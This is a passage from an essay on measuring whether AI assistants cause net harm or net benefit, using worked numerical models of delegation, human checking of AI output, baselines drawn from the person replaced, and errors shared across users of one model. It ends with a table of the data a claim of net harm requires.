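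Only the AI designed for personal trips helps, even though its average penalty on a test of all trips is twice that of the other AI. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the best AI for delegation can outperform the most accurate standalone AI by an arbitrarily large factor. Finding the best design is computationally hard in general. In simulations, designers who repeatedly improved the AI for the cases people gave it often got good results, but not always the best possible.

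This supports testing AI on the decisions people delegate to it, but it also shows the danger of wider use. If an employer required staff to use the personal-trip assistant for business travel, its errors would be enormous. In the model, people know how well the AI performs in each category. Many real users don't, so a specialized assistant may need to recognize and decline tasks it does badly.

### When a more accurate AI leads to more errors

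Greenwood and colleagues assume that people delegate only when it improves the decision. In the model by Huang and colleagues, people also care about effort, and they can check the AI's work. As a result, a better AI can lead to more mistakes.

In the paper's illustrative example, a worker gains 8 points for a success and loses 6 for a failure. One worker is right 75% of the time and is so bad at spotting the AI's mistakes that checking isn't worthwhile. The effort of doing a task by hand subtracts 1 point. Working by hand gives this worker an average of 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5 points. Delegating to an AI that is right 65% of the time gives 3.1 points, so the worker does everything by hand and is wrong 25% of the time.

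If the AI's accuracy rises to 70%, delegating gives 3.8 points. The worker now delegates everything and checks nothing, so the error rate rises to 30%. The effort saved is worth more to the worker than the lost accuracy, though perhaps not to the employer. This conflict between worker and employer would disappear if the AI became more than 75% accurate.

Workers with the same unaided error rate can also end up with very different error rates when they use an AI. Suppose a worker loses 2 points instead of 1 for doing the task by hand, and the AI is right 65% of the time. A worker who can't check effectively delegates everything, and the error rate rises from 25% to 35%. A worker who is good at checking also delegates everything but catches about 71% of the AI's mistakes, so the error rate falls to about 16%.

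A benchmark that compared the AI alone with these workers would find the workers more accurate. It wouldn't measure the benefit for the good checker or show that the weak checker would delegate anyway. Predicting an assistant's effect therefore requires testing how well its users catch errors, as well as how well they do the task. Real workers may take more pride in accuracy than the model assumes, or fear being caught, so these numbers show what can happen rather than how common it is.

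### Objections to comparing AI with the person replaced

This baseline appears to justify giving worse products to people with worse alternatives. If people without a doctor would choose the wrong care 45% of the time, a chatbot that is wrong 44% of the time passes. But passing shows only that the chatbot is better than no chatbot. If the company could cheaply reduce the error rate to 20%, selling the worse version would leave 24 more people in every 100 with the wrong care. In the terms of Richens and colleagues, the better version could be the default against which the company's conduct is judged.

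A regulator can use both a minimum standard for everyone, which protects users from careless design, and a test of net harm, which shows whether releasing the product helps. The two can conflict if the standard is so strict that a company withdraws a chatbot that was helping people with no other source of advice. The regulator should then count the harm from withdrawal too, though it could also give the company a deadline to fix the product.

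Another objection is that a good total can hide people whom the tool harms. Reporting results separately for each group can show which groups it harms and suggest a remedy. In the favorable workplace, turning the assistant off for experts would prevent 40 errors instead of 35. Group results would not show harm to individuals within a group, so courts would still have to examine particular cases.

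The break-even rate also ignores whether errors happen together. If 1,000 clinics each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a new disease, about 100 will be wrong, and almost certainly fewer than 150. If all of them rely on the same model, there could be a 10% chance that every clinic is wrong at once. The expected number of errors is the same, but the shared failure could overwhelm hospitals or let the disease spread before anyone notices. Where such failures would be disastrous, a strict fixed standard may be better than a comparison with individual people. However, a company can correct a shared error everywhere with a single update.

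The most practical objection is that before a product is released, nobody knows who will delegate decisions to it, and companies publish little about this afterward. But a rough estimate may be enough. In the example of novices and experts, if exactly a third of the delegated decisions come from novices, a tool with a 10% error rate breaks even. A firm that expects novices to make up between 50% and 80% of that use can approve the tool without knowing the exact share. If the plausible range includes a third, the firm can offer the tool only to novices at first and measure use before offering it more widely.

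The OpenAI studies show that a company can count AI use by department, occupation and length of task. Error rates for people working without AI are harder to obtain, especially now that many people refuse to work without it. Companies could measure these rates before introducing a tool, or delay access for a randomly chosen group and measure that group's errors in the meantime.

### The minimum data for a claim of net harm

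A randomized trial of access can measure the net change directly, without separate estimates of who delegates or how often they are wrong. It has to measure the outcome that matters, such as patients' health, and its result applies only to similar people using a similar tool. Without such a trial, or to apply its result to other users, a claim that AI does net harm or net good needs at least the following:

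| What to measure | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| How many decisions each group delegates, by type of task | The average user or a benchmark's task list may stand in for the real ones |
| What those people would have done otherwise | A chatbot may get credit for replacing a guess when it replaced a doctor |
| How often that alternative would have been wrong on the same decisions | The AI's mistakes have no baseline |
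| How often the final decision is wrong with AI, after any checking | The AI's own accuracy may hide good or bad supervision |
| How much damage each kind of error does, including errors that many users share | Many trivial improvements may outweigh a few disasters in the count |
| How many decisions people make with and without AI | Extra work, and the extra errors in it, may go uncounted |

All of these figures need to cover the same period, because models, users and unaided skill change over time. The estimates can be rough, as long as the claim holds across their plausible range. A count of harmful conversations or a benchmark score supplies part of one row, so neither can establish whether the total is positive or negative.
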